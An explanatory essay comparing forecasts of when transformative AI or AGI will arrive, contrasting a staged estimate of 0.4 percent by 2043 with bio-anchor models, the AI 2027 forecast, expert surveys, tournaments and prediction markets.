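AI that meets an easier definition would probably arrive earlier, leaving more time to recover from a war or a ban. If that halved the chance of derailment, the last estimate would be 41 percent. So the probability of some form of AGI, based on the pair's own numbers, is well inside the judges' range.

Sanders replied to Christiano that he and Allyn-Feuer had used the contest's main definition, and would have given higher probabilities for a looser one, such as AI as smart as people or AI that more than doubles the world's economic output. Christiano said he seldom thinks about "this relatively extreme definition". He suspected that some of the paper's low numbers meant only that there would probably be some task AI couldn't do. He pointed out that AIs could also find tasks humans can't do, but would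 be wrong to conclude that humans can't have much economic impact. He partly blamed Open Philanthropy, which he said might as well have asked when electricity production would grow 100,000-fold.

The definition matters most where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders draw a conclusion about safety. They write that the fundamental problems of alignment and existential risk will not become pressing within twenty years, so there is time to work on them. The 0.4 percent estimate doesn't support this, because they also say that cost is irrelevant when a single act could destroy humanity, and by their numbers an expensive AGI by 2043 is many times more likely than a cheap one. At most, the estimate is reassuring about AI replacing people throughout the economy.

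### Later deadlines

The deadline is part of the definition too. Sanders describes his expectations as an S-shaped curve. He considers success extremely unlikely in the short term and more likely in the medium term. After that, each year without success would lower his estimate for the next year, because the delay suggests that some ingredient is missing and hard to find. His rough estimate of 3 percent for 2053 is near the bottom of the curve. He thought the steep part might be more than twenty years away and was "much more open-minded about forty".

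For 2100, the paper gives these probabilities:

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Learning faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
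| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All steps | 0.4% | 41% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat manufacturing as almost certain to catch up by 2100. They write that doubting this would be like arguing in 1880 that nobody could ever make enough cars for every home. A war or depression could stop work on AGI for decades and still leave time to finish before 2100. Only a lasting inability to build AGI, or a lasting loss of interest in it, would prevent that.

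Extending the deadline by 57 years, to 2100, multiplies the estimate by about 100. Keeping the 2043 deadline but using the loosest definition in the earlier table multiplies it by more than 50. A reader who hears only that AGI is "less than 1 percent likely" could easily miss how much that figure depends on the deadline and the definition.

### The same researchers, decades apart

Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades, even when the event seems to be the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In the survey, conducted in October 2023, they asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 answers combined to give a 50 percent chance by 2047. They also asked when machines would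 be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 774 answers combined to give a 50 percent chance by 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The gap can't come from slow adoption, because both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

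AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran a newer round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. The dates moved closer but were still 56 years apart.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
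|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They mention that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. People had also been asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job may well have made them more cautious. If so, something similar could happen to readers of the 2043 paper, who work through walking robots, swimming lessons and chip factories before they reach an overall probability.

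The form of the question mattered too. Some people gave the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others gave the chance for particular years. For machines that can do every task, a 50 percent chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's. The contest used the second form, which produced later dates.

None of this shows which answer is right, but it suggests that surveys about full automation don't simply record settled opinions. It also means that two forecasts need nearly identical wording before anyone can treat the difference between them as a disagreement about AI.

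Thresholds that leave out physical work give much earlier dates. The forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, meaning roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. These are different people from those in the survey, and probably more optimistic, so only part of the difference comes from the threshold.

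### What AI can do and what people use it for

Deployment at scale is a separate condition from ability, and in 2026 deployment lagged far behind. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that scores on a well-known programming test rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a year. Yet the share of businesses using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, was below 10 percent in nearly every department. Individuals adopted AI much faster than organisations did. Generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

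Even keen users rely on AI for only part of their work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. By then the best models could do difficult calculations in theoretical physics for a few dollars, so lack of ability can't be the only reason use was uneven.

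Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such obstacles as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to speed up drug testing. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

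They also call AI a transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had already used the word this broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where their examples of transformative but "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. So a person can consistently call AI transformative and still expect it to fall short of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's target.

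The pair also use electricity as a precedent. Factory owners at first just replaced their steam engines with electric motors, and only later redesigned their factories to take full advantage of them. Videoconferencing is a more recent example. The business case for it was much the same in 2019 as in 2023, but companies reconsidered only because of the pandemic.

The ten steps include having enough chips, power and robots, but not the time companies need to reorganise around them. If the definition includes deployment, the ten steps aren't sufficient and the estimate should be even lower. But the omission matters less than it seems. The paper bases its chip and robot requirements on automating a tenth of the world's work, and companies could hand over that much long before they finished reorganising. AI that could do nearly any job could also do much of the reorganising, or run new companies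 that wouldn't need to reorganise.

A long delay in adopting AI could still decide the forecast. Someone might expect AI to be able to do nearly all work by 2035 but think companies will need 15 years to put it to use. This person would be far more optimistic about AI than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, yet would also expect the world to miss the 2043 deadline.

Most forecasters in one recent study seem to expect a gap between AI's abilities and its economic effect. *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the 2026 study, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. Even assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, every group except AI industry insiders typically forecast economic growth of 4 percent a year or less.

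### What a shared definition would leave

The contest literally described AI that can do nearly all work at the cost of human labor, whether or not it is widely deployed. For that event, the paper's numbers give 0.9 percent, or 1.4 percent if the robot requirement is also dropped. The lowest estimate among the judges was about 10 percent, so at least a sevenfold disagreement would remain even if everyone forecast the same event. Some judges may have had a looser event in mind, though, since the contest's footnote invited entrants to write about related ideas.

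The survey of AI researchers is a useful comparison because its wording was at least as strict about ability and cost. Even on the question about occupations, which produced the later dates, the combined answers in 2023 put the chance at 10 percent by 2037, and therefore above 10 percent by 2043. Differences of definition can't explain why the paper's figure is so much lower.

The algorithm step explains little of the remaining difference, because even setting its probability to 100 percent would less than double the estimate.

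The larger disagreement is about what happens next. Given the algorithms, the pair's probabilities for the other four technology steps multiply to

0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.018

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see less than a 2 percent chance that everything else will be ready by 2043, even if somebody finds the algorithms by then and no disaster intervenes. Sanders expects a long wait between the first AGI and transformative AGI, and Christiano expects a much shorter one. No choice of definition can settle this, because they disagree about how many years will pass between the first AGI at any price and AGI that is cheap and widespread.

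The wait for AI that can do computer work now looks short, because the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Robots, power stations and companies change more slowly, and they are now the main reason to expect a long wait.

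## Why do other staged models give higher odds?

Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, other forecasters have divided the path to powerful AI into parts. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing a developer would need to train a transformative AI and how much one would be able to buy. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, relied partly on durations, such as how long AI would take to get from one milestone to the next. Neither forecast multiplies probabilities of success, and both give powerful AI far better odds of arriving by 2043 than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do.

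### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Cotra's model compares two quantities. The first is the number of operations needed to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so she based several guesses on biology. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOPS for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, performs about 10^24 operations, which gives a low guess. A very high guess is the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The guesses in between are based on training a network about as powerful as a brain, which takes more computing if the AI has to learn tasks that last for weeks instead of seconds. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*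 explains, Cotra spread 90 percent of her probability over these guesses and kept 10 percent for the possibility that they are all much too low.

The other quantity is how much computing a developer will be able to afford. Cotra forecast the largest sum anyone would spend on training, the number of operations a dollar would buy, and the efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020. The chance that somebody can afford to train transformative AI by a given year is then

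P(operations needed ≤ spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency)

This kind of model also multiplies, but it multiplies quantities rather than probabilities, so a gain in one can offset a shortfall in another. If chips turn out ten times worse than expected and algorithms ten times better, the forecast date stays the same. In a model built from pass-or-fail steps, the chips would count as a failed step despite the better algorithms.

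Cotra got a median of 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called this the most informative forecast of transformative AI he knew of. That may help explain why the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest started from odds so different from those of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, with a 35 percent chance by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought AI only had to automate most machine learning research, because it could then speed up the rest. She had previously pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

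### One wrong growth rate

By early 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, traced most of the error in Cotra's forecast to a single input. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about 200 percent more efficient, which is a tripling each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, and had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

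Alexander took the newer figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, they imply that effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Alexander puts the growth required at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than this suggests because she expected spending growth to slow. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which lets AI speed up AI research, gave a median of 2043. When Crox put the newer figures into it, he got 2030.

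Correcting one or two numbers in Cotra's 2020 model brings it impressively close to what forecasters believed six years later. But the original model gave a date as early as 2030 less than a 10 percent chance. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that it was overconfident because Cotra entered some growth rates as single values instead of ranges. A model's forecast can therefore be far too confident even if the model lets progress in one area make up for a lack of progress in another.

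Other critics were partly right. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some new kind of AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant. He was right that the dates were too late, but no such AI had appeared by February 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist correctly complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two loosely estimated inputs, but he was thinking mainly of the falling price of computing, and the input that mattered was algorithms. Alexander found that the strangest anchors make little difference because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result, though he couldn't tell whether this was good design or luck.

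Cotra now works at METR, and her view has changed again. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

### Where the gap with 0.4 percent comes from

Cotra's original forecast gave about a 15 percent chance by 2036 and 50 percent by 2052. A straight line between those two points gives about 30 percent for 2043, about 75 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate.

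Much of this gap comes from what each forecast requires. Cotra's date is the point at which somebody can afford to train the AI. It doesn't require robots or a massive expansion of chip production, and it makes no allowance for wars or bans. Adding those requirements, with the probabilities that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give them, produces

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.377 = 0.031

or about 3 percent. The extra requirements therefore account for a factor of about ten. That leaves a factor of about eight, the difference between Cotra's 30 percent and the 3.8 percent that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give to the algorithm, learning and cost steps together.

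Some of that factor comes from the inputs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain is about 100,000 times Cotra's. In her model, a requirement 100,000 times higher delays the date by about nine years, since 3.6^9 is about 100,000. Her chance for 2043 would then be roughly what she originally gave for 2034, a little under 15 percent. This leaves a factor of three or four for all the other differences between the forecasts, including how they combine their parts. The comparison is rough, because Cotra models the cost of training an AI and the 2043 estimate concerns the cost of running one. Still, it suggests that Cotra's odds are higher mostly because her requirement is lower, and only partly because she doesn't use a list of hurdles.

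### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI might take over AI research and then surpass people at everything. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later than the date in the title, which readers often took as a prediction.

The dates came from AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast uses two methods. The first extends a trend in time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. The second, called benchmarks and gaps, works in stages. It estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench,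 a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close each gap between that test and real engineering, such as longer projects, more code and less feedback. A computer draws a duration for each gap from the forecaster's range, adds up the durations, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of dates.

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the results for Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who built the forecast, and for a team at the forecasting company FutureSearch. The dates are medians, with ranges in brackets.

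| Forecaster | Benchmarks and gaps | After allowing for other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch's "other factors" included government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and trouble at the AI companies. These are much the same events that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat as derailments. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that such events remove 62 percent of the probability, while FutureSearch estimates that they delay the median by about a year. Both estimates can be reasonable, because a short delay matters most to a forecaster who expects AI to arrive just before the deadline.

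### The critique of the growth curve

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long analysis of the forecast's mathematics. The main objection was to the curve for time horizons. If the horizon doubles every five months, growth is exponential. But the forecast also gave substantial weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

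5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether AI can initially do one-hour tasks or only one-second tasks. The choice of curve therefore affects the forecast far more than the data does. titotal also found that the curve fitted past progress poorly, and worried about people basing life decisions on it.

The forecasters based the curve on the idea that an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must become infinite at some point if such an AI is built. That is a fair argument that growth in the horizon will eventually speed up, but it doesn't show that the speedup has begun or that 10 percent is the right rate.

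Lifland accepted some of the criticism and changed the model. By AI Futures Project's account, the changes moved his dates noticeably but not greatly later, and he still gave a substantial probability to superhuman coders by 2027. The group released a new model at the end of 2025. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, it forecast automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo's own prediction was around 2030.

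AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's new median as mid-2028, about a year and a half earlier than his estimate from three months before. The milestone was now the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added other ways to forecast this milestone, partly because people still disagreed so much about the shape of the time-horizon curve. Their favourite method starts from how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expected the gain to double every five months, and guessed that the milestone would come at 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.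 If the gain in August was only 0.04, which he considered something like a lower bound, it would take 8.9 doublings and the date would be the spring of 2030. A starting gain 25 times smaller therefore delays the milestone by less than two years. The forecast is much more sensitive to the growth itself, because the milestone may never come if the doubling stops.

The three forecasters' overall views in August still differed widely:

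| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns altogether.

Then, in November, METR reported the finding described earlier, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of that below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three. They now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, again if nobody deliberately slows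 down. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could replace a company's research staff, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

METR's report is weak support for such a large change because outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it considered the data proprietary. The group's record is another reason for caution, since Kokotajlo's expected date moved a few years later and then earlier again within about a year. But errors of two or three years matter little to a forecast for 2043. Even Lifland's August median leaves 13 years to build robots, chip factories and power stations, none of which the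 coding milestone requires.

### Five stages in twenty years

An invented example shows how much the method alone can change an answer. Suppose a project has five stages, each of which can start only when the previous one is finished. A forecaster expects each stage to take four years on average but is very unsure. Each year, a stage under way has about a 22 percent chance of finishing, however long it has already taken, so some stages will take a few months and others more than a decade. The project should take 20 years on average.

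The chance that a stage isn't finished after four years is 0.78^4, or 37 percent, so it has a 63 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance that all five stages finish within their own four years is

0.63^5 = 0.10

or about 10 percent.

To find the chance that the whole project fits into 20 years, imagine that there is always another stage to start. On average, five stages would finish in 20 years, and the project succeeds if at least five do. The Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of random events in a fixed period, provides the answer. With e equal to about 2.718,

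P(at least five) = 1 − e^−5 × (1 + 5 + 5²/2 + 5³/6 + 5⁴/24) = 0.56

The five terms in brackets stand for finishing zero, one, two, three or four stages. So a forecaster with the same beliefs gets 56 percent by adding the durations and 10 percent by multiplying the chances that each stage is on time.

The product is lower because a quick stage can't make up for a slow one. If four stages take two years each and the fifth takes nine, the project finishes in 17 years, but it still counts as a failure in the product because the fifth stage took more than four years. In this example, 82 percent of the projects that finish within 20 years have at least one stage that takes more than four.

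As with Christiano's five quantities, better conditioning wouldn't make the two methods agree, because the stages are independent. If one hidden cause made all five stages take equally long, both methods would give 63 percent.

### What adding leaves out

A forecaster who gives every stage an average length assumes that somebody will eventually finish it. Multiplying is the right way to account for the chance that some stages are impossible. If each of the five stages has a 10 percent chance of being impossible, the chance that all five are possible is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, and the chance of finishing within 20 years falls from 56 to 33 percent. If each has a 40 percent chance of being impossible, the chance of finishing in that time falls to about 4 percent.

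A staged model also gives odds that are too high if it leaves out a stage. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that the benchmarks-and-gaps method has been unreliable in the past, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the ones on the list. One reply is that, although people once thought an AI would need general intelligence to master chess, earlier tests were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder needs. In the invented example, adding one forgotten stage of the same kind lowers the chance from 56 to 38 percent, and adding two lowers it to 24 percent.

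Good forecasters make some allowance for both problems. Cotra put 10 percent on requirements beyond all her anchors, and Lifland put 10 percent on dates after October 2070. Halstead's model gave almost a 90 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, and he cut it to 80 percent, partly for reasons he couldn't name. Lifland had made a similar adjustment in 2025, choosing 2030 when his model's output was December 2028. He wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the later date now looked more accurate. These allowances are guesses, though, and the addition itself doesn't require them.

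The example is unfair to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who ask whether each step will succeed by 2043 and don't limit it to a few years of its own. Work on the steps can overlap, since researchers can look for algorithms while engineers improve robots. If the five stages in the example could run side by side for 20 years, each would have a 99.3 percent chance of finishing, and multiplying those chances would correctly give 97 percent. Adding is right only where one stage has to wait for another.

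The learning step is the clearest case of waiting in the 2043 estimate, because its 40 percent probability depends on when the algorithms and computers arrive. A forecast that included dates would treat early and late arrivals separately.

Their figures for 2100 suggest that they mostly doubt how soon the technology will arrive, not whether it is possible. Their technology steps multiply to 57 percent for 2100, compared with 1.1 percent for 2043, so most of the probability missing from the 2043 figure is in scenarios where the technology arrives between those dates. A forecast of when each part will be ready would show how late it arrives.

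## What do surveys, tournaments and markets say?

Most people who forecast AGI answer a single question, such as how likely AGI is by 2050, instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Their answers show how far the 0.4 percent estimate is from what other informed people believe, though not which of the ten steps is wrong. Hardly anyone else uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's exact definition, so each comparison has to allow for differences in how the question is worded.

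### A forecast that ignores what AI can do

The simplest approach ignores everything known about AI's abilities. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who knows only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much they have invested, and that they haven't yet succeeded. According to Open Philanthropy, which published the report, he defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. This definition doesn't require robots or deployment at scale.

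The method adapts a classic puzzle, as Karnofsky explains. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far can still estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Davidson treats the history of AI as a series of attempts with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure makes a high chance harder to believe. Suppose a forecaster would have given the very first attempt a probability p, and n attempts have since failed. In a simple version of the method, the chance of success within the next m attempts is

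m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

Counting one attempt a year from 1956, when the field began, gives 65 failures by 2021 and 15 more attempts by 2036. If the first attempt had even odds of success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15/81, or 19 percent, but even odds would have been an unreasonable estimate for 1956. If the first attempt had a 1 in 300 chance, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 15/379, or 4 percent.

Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and by computing power. Both have grown so quickly that the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made, which raises the odds of AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* gives his central estimate as 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, assuming AGI did not already exist. He estimated 13 percent by 2060 (range 3 to 25) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35).

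A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was or give it a sensible probability. The objection about the probability is fair, since changing that probability from 1/2 to 1/300 changes the answer almost fivefold. The starting date matters less than one might expect, because most of the research and computing is recent even if people have in some sense been trying for 10,000 years.

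Linear interpolation between Davidson's estimates gives a 9 or 10 percent chance of AGI by 2043. The closest event in the 2043 paper is cheap AGI, with no requirement for robots or mass deployment, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers give that a probability of 1.4 percent. So their evidence has to count heavily against early AGI, not just fail to support it. For 2100, however, their estimate of 41 percent is twice Davidson's, even though their definition is much more demanding.

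### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked in teams through four stages, and the rules encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Open Philanthropy later gave the institute a $75,000 prize, separate from those in its own contest, and Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

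The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The table gives their median answers.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists by 2030? | 1% | 3% |
| By 2050? | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| By 2100? | 75% | 85% |
| When will one AI system pass four set tests? | 2060 | 2046 |
| Will cheap AI fully replace human labour, or change the world as much, by 2070? | 13% | 25% |
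| Will the world economy grow more than 15% in a year by 2070? | 3.8% | 16% |
| By 2100? | 3% | 10% |

The four tests were expert-level questions, programming problems, an old video game and a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. The last three rows come from a survey that followed the tournament and offered no reward for accuracy. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, five of whom specialised in AI.

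The answers about growth are inconsistent. An economy that has grown 15 percent in a single year by 2070 has also done so by 2100, so the probability for 2100 can't be lower. Yet both groups gave a lower probability for 2100, with the AI specialists going from 15 percent to 5 percent. The same number of people answered each time. Careful forecasters evidently don't hold stable views about such small probabilities.

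The question about cheap AI that replaces human labour is the closest to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition. They gave no figure for 2070, but interpolating linearly between Sanders's rough 3 percent for 2053 and the paper's 41 percent for 2100 gives about 17 percent. The superforecasters gave a lower figure, 13 percent, so the pair were not unusually pessimistic about the next fifty years by the standards of good forecasters in 2022. Forecasters who gave 13 percent for 2070 would presumably have given no more than a few percent for 2043.

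The teams' written summaries help explain the gap between the groups. In one team, people who expected AGI soon were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others looked back at about 75 years of failed optimism. Another team thought its majority might be drastically underestimating near-term progress. It wrote that more data and computing were unlikely to overcome every obstacle, but that not every obstacle had to be overcome. A third pointed out that war could halt progress but could also start an arms race. Ngo later made a similar objection to the derailment steps.

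### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which checked the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both groups had also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7 percent chance, and the experts 24.6 percent.

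The four results favour the experts' view of AI by a ratio much closer to 2.5 to 1, the ratio between the two groups' average probabilities, than to 65 to 1. The higher figure, about 65 to 1, comes from multiplying each group's four probabilities together, which treats the results as unrelated even though all four came from the same surge in language models.

The experts may also have been right about AI partly because they expected everything to move fast. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

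The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reached a similar result with different people. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

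The olympiad result is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on tests. It is only weak evidence about when AI will do nearly all work, because someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still misjudge how long the economy will take to change.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026.

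To count as AGI for the panel, a system must outperform, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a professional who is better than 90 percent of their colleagues. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median of 2047.

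These answers imply a rough probability for 2043. A straight line between 25 percent in 2039 and 50 percent in 2050 gives 34 percent, and multiplying by the 80 percent chance that it happens at all gives 27 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require robots, chips and power, so a fair comparison should include their own probabilities for those steps:

0.27 × 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.075

That is about 7 percent, nearly 20 times their estimate. The derailment steps should not be multiplied in, because survey respondents could already allow for wars and bans when predicting what will happen.

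The question asks what the panel will believe. An expert could expect AGI in 2035 but think that colleagues will argue about it until 2045. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an early report after readers objected to how it had presented a similar question, in which people predicted the panel's judgement. The critic titotal, who had also picked apart the growth curve in *AI 2027*, published a full explanation of the error.

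Another question asked how important AI will be by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that it will rank with agriculture or the rise of humans, and the superforecasters gave about 32 percent. That outcome is far closer to the loose sense of "transformative AI" than to the 2043 paper's definition, but the answers show that by 2026 many experts and superforecasters thought a historic change within 14 years was a serious possibility.

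### Prediction sites

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, expect much earlier dates. In 2026 their median for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with a 25 percent chance by March 2028 and 75 percent by October 2036. That implies a probability above 75 percent by 2043, or about 190 times Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure.

The criteria explain some of this. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question to a play-money market, requires the system to pass a two-hour conversation with text, images and sound, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also answer hard questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. The criteria don't require anyone to use the system, and they set no limit on its cost. Manifold's expected date was 2036, later than the Metaculus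 median, but an expected date is an average, so a few people betting on 2090 can make it years later.

Answers to the site's other questions suggest that its users don't expect AGI to end human work. Five years after AGI, they expect about 40 percent of the US population covered by employment statistics to have jobs, compared with about 60 percent now. They expect the world economy to be growing at 7.4 percent a year, well below the 15 percent in the tournament's definition of transformative AI. Only about 30 people answered each of these questions, compared with 1,900 for the AGI date, so their answers may not represent the views of the larger group.

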